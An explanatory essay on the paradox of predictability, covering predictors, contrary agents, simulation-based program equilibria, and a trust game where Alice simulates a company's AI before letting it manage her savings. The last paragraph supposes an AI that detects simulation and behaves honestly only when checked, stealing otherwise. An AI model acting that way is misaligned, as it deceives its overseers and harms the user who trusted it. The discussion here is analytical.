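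This problem doesn't arise if the prediction never reaches the box. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, credits Rummens and Cuypers (2010) with emphasizing that the announcement must be a physical event in the same world as the box. An observer outside that world could see that the predictor will say "green", work out that the box will then flash red, and be right. Determinism fixes which light will flash, but someone inside the world may not be able to announce it correctly, because the announcement affects which light flashes.

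Ismael also explains why determinism doesn't imply that a perfect predictor could exist inside the world. Such a predictor would need to know everything that can affect a future event. But influences that have not yet reached the predictor can still affect the event, and the predictor can't rule them out from local facts, however many it has. Dorst thinks the paradox needs a different explanation, based on what laws of nature are. For a sealed computer, though, missing influences are not the main obstacle, because step 5 still follows even when a developer knows the computer's whole program and blocks every outside input.

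Dorst compares the paradox with Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself stop, then does the opposite. In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2023) denies that the paradox shows that a deterministic universe is fundamentally unpredictable and therefore leaves room for free will. The red and green box supports that objection, since anyone who doesn't have to give it the prediction can easily predict what it will do.

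Step 2 of the argument fails if the prediction is sealed. If the developer writes down a prediction of the paper-buying agent's next order, seals it in an envelope and opens it after the purchase, the agent can't respond to the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, closed boxes likewise keep the chooser from responding to the prediction.

Copying also lets a developer test whether any prediction would stay correct once the agent heard it, which nobody can do with the person choosing breakfast. The developer tells one copy "you will order from supplier A" and another "you will order from supplier B", keeping everything else the same as for the original. If either copy does what it was told it would do, the developer can give the original that prediction and be right. If each orders from the other supplier, no announcement of a supplier would be correct. The developer still knows how the agent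 will respond to each announcement, and can write that down and seal it in an envelope.

### An agent that runs its own predictor

A chooser who can work out the prediction can defy it, even if it is sealed in an envelope. According to Ismael, in Michael Scriven's 1965 version of the paradox, the contrary chooser has the same information as the predictor, simulates the predictor's calculation and does the opposite of the result.

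If the predictor and the agent are both programs, they can end up in an endless loop. The predictor runs the agent to find its choice, the agent runs the predictor to find its prediction, that predictor runs the agent again, and so on. Neither ever produces an answer, even though each has complete access to the other's code.

One fix is to give the predictor a much larger computing budget. Suppose the agent has a million steps and must choose supplier A if it runs out, while the predictor has a billion. If the agent tries to simulate the predictor, it runs out of steps. The predictor can run the agent for all million steps, including the failed simulation, and predict that it will choose A. If the budgets were reversed, the agent could finish simulating the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts. With equal budgets, neither can normally simulate all of the other's work and still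 have steps left for its own. A larger budget doesn't help a predictor that has to announce its prediction before the agent chooses, because the agent can then do the opposite without simulating anything.

Another fix is to end the simulation at a random point. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) applies this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The players submit programs that can read each other's code. Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

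When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but one of them eventually draws the immediate option and cooperates. Every program above it copies that choice, so both players cooperate. The average number of nested simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 19 if ε is 5%, and the chance of needing 100 or more is then about 0.6%. Each level needs its own random draw, because simulations that reused the same seed in the same way would all make the same draw and might never stop. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program also defects, except for the 5% of the time when it cooperates without simulating its opponent.

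An earlier solution, by Moshe Tennenholtz, was a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this is fragile, since two slightly different versions of the program would defect against each other. Other researchers have proposed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will. Such proofs may be impossible for a large neural network, whereas simulation only requires running it.

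With three players, random stopping may never end the simulations. Each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. With ε at 5%, that average is 1.9, which would give more than 600 simulations at the tenth level. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε, and this count sets how many levels of simulation it may start. The program passes a shortened list to those it simulates, so they have fewer levels left and the process must end. The researchers also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every stable outcome that Tennenholtz's approach allows.

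Random stopping makes the calculation finish, but it doesn't make a contrary agent predictable. Suppose the agent orders from supplier A with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the predictor and does the opposite. The predictor runs the agent once, with fresh random numbers, and reports its order. If *p* is the probability that the agent orders from A, then

*p* = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 1/(2 − ε). With ε at 5%, *p* is about 51%, and the predictor is right half the time, no better than a coin flip. The repair works in the prisoner's dilemma because Oesterheld's programs try to match each other.

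The loop never starts if only one side can simulate the other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes Alice deciding whether to let a company's AI manage $100,000 of her savings. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If the company has told it to cheat, Alice loses the $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. Without a way to check what the AI will do, Alice expects to be cheated and refuses.

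Now suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI to see what it will do. The company would cheat if Alice never checked, but checking would waste money if the company were always honest. In the new stable outcome, both sides therefore choose at random. Let *d* be the probability that the company cheats. In thousands of dollars, trusting the AI without simulating it is worth 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* to Alice, and simulating it first is worth 25(1 − *d*) − 7. These are equal when *d* is 7%. The company is indifferent between honesty and cheating when Alice trusts the AI without simulating it one time in six, because a one-in-six chance of $150,000 is worth $25,000 on average, the same as it earns by being honest. Alice therefore simulates five times in six. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000, compared with nothing if Alice refuses.

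Cheaper simulation makes the company cheat less without making Alice simulate more often. If a simulation cost $1,000, the company would cheat only 1% of the time, and Alice would still simulate five times in six. Simulation can also hurt both sides. In another of the paper's examples, one business partner could simulate the other's choice of password and steal the savings it protects, so the other partner refuses to go into business at all.

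Kovařík and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem resembles this trust game, except that Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule and doesn't weigh the cost of predicting. Their results, like Aaronson's argument, assume that the AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation, or at least can't act on the difference. If it could do both, the company could tell it to be honest whenever Alice is checking and to steal the money otherwise. The company could also show Alice one program and run another.
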